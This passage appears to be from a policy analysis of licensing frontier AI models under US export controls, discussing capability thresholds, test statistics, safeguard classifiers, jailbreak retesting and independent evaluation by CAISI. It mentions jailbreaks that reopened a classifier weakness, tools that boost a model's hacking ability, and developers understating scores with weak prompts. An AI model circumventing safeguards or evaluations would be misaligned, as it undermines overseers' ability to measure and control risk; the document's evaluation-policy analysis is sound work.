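METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, which commonly name abilities that would call for stronger protection. A licence requirement would have to be much more precise than most of these policies are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

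A model scores higher when testers give it more attempts or better tools, or switch off its safeguards. Companies have not agreed on a test method. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of a baseline as an open question and standard tests as work in progress. Chance also affects scores. In the joint British and American evaluation, the open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%, so ten attempts could not show whether that rate was above or below a threshold of 20%.

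BIS could deal with much of this by setting the test method in the rule. Total processing performance is also a convention, since no chip always runs at its peak speed, and it works because everyone calculates it the same way. A capability entry could specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 failures in a row. A March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found that a full attempt at a similar exercise cost about £65. At that price, 59 attempts would cost less than £4,000, which is little for a company that trains such models.

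A fixed test still shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a patient attacker may get it to do more. The test also goes out of date quickly. The same British report found that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on the exercise to completing more than half of it. A threshold that singled out the most dangerous model at the start would have caught ordinary ones by the end. BIS could set the threshold relative to the best model that anyone can download and review it every few months, but companies would then have to plan around a threshold that keeps changing.

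**Updates change the product.** Fable 5 behaved differently on 1 July than on 12 June because Anthropic had added a classifier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raise the same difficulty even without an update. They share a model, so a test with safeguards off should give them the same score, although one is far harder to misuse.

Hosted models need two tests. The first measures the model without safeguards and determines whether it is on the list. The second measures the safeguards around a particular product, and a developer that passes could offer that product to the public without a licence. The developer would repeat the first test after further training and the second whenever it loosened a safeguard. This follows the logic of the encryption rules.

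"Loosening" needs a careful definition. Anthropic said it would keep adjusting the new classifier to block fewer harmless requests, and each adjustment could restore the weakness that Amazon found. A modest rule would require companies to rerun every known jailbreak before an adjustment goes live, which they can automate. Outside tools are a bigger gap, because someone may write a program that makes an unchanged model much better at hacking, and only regular retesting would detect this.

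The developer often runs the test. It knows the model best, but it loses sales if the score is too high. It might lower the score without lying, by choosing weak prompts or stopping the test early. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's blueprint for AI rights, made this point about the June case in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* and called for independent testing in place of companies' blog posts.

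Exporters already classify their own goods, and BIS penalises those that get it wrong. Self-testing could work the same way if the developer kept full records and an outsider could repeat the tests. CAISI is the obvious candidate to repeat them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with all five of the largest American developers (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Developers often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other departments can join the tests (News Ghana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

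CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the Commerce Department, which also sends the letters. It has no permanent basis in law. If CAISI's score decided whether a company needed a licence, the company would want to see how CAISI reached that score and have time to object, as licence applicants do when BIS intends to refuse them.
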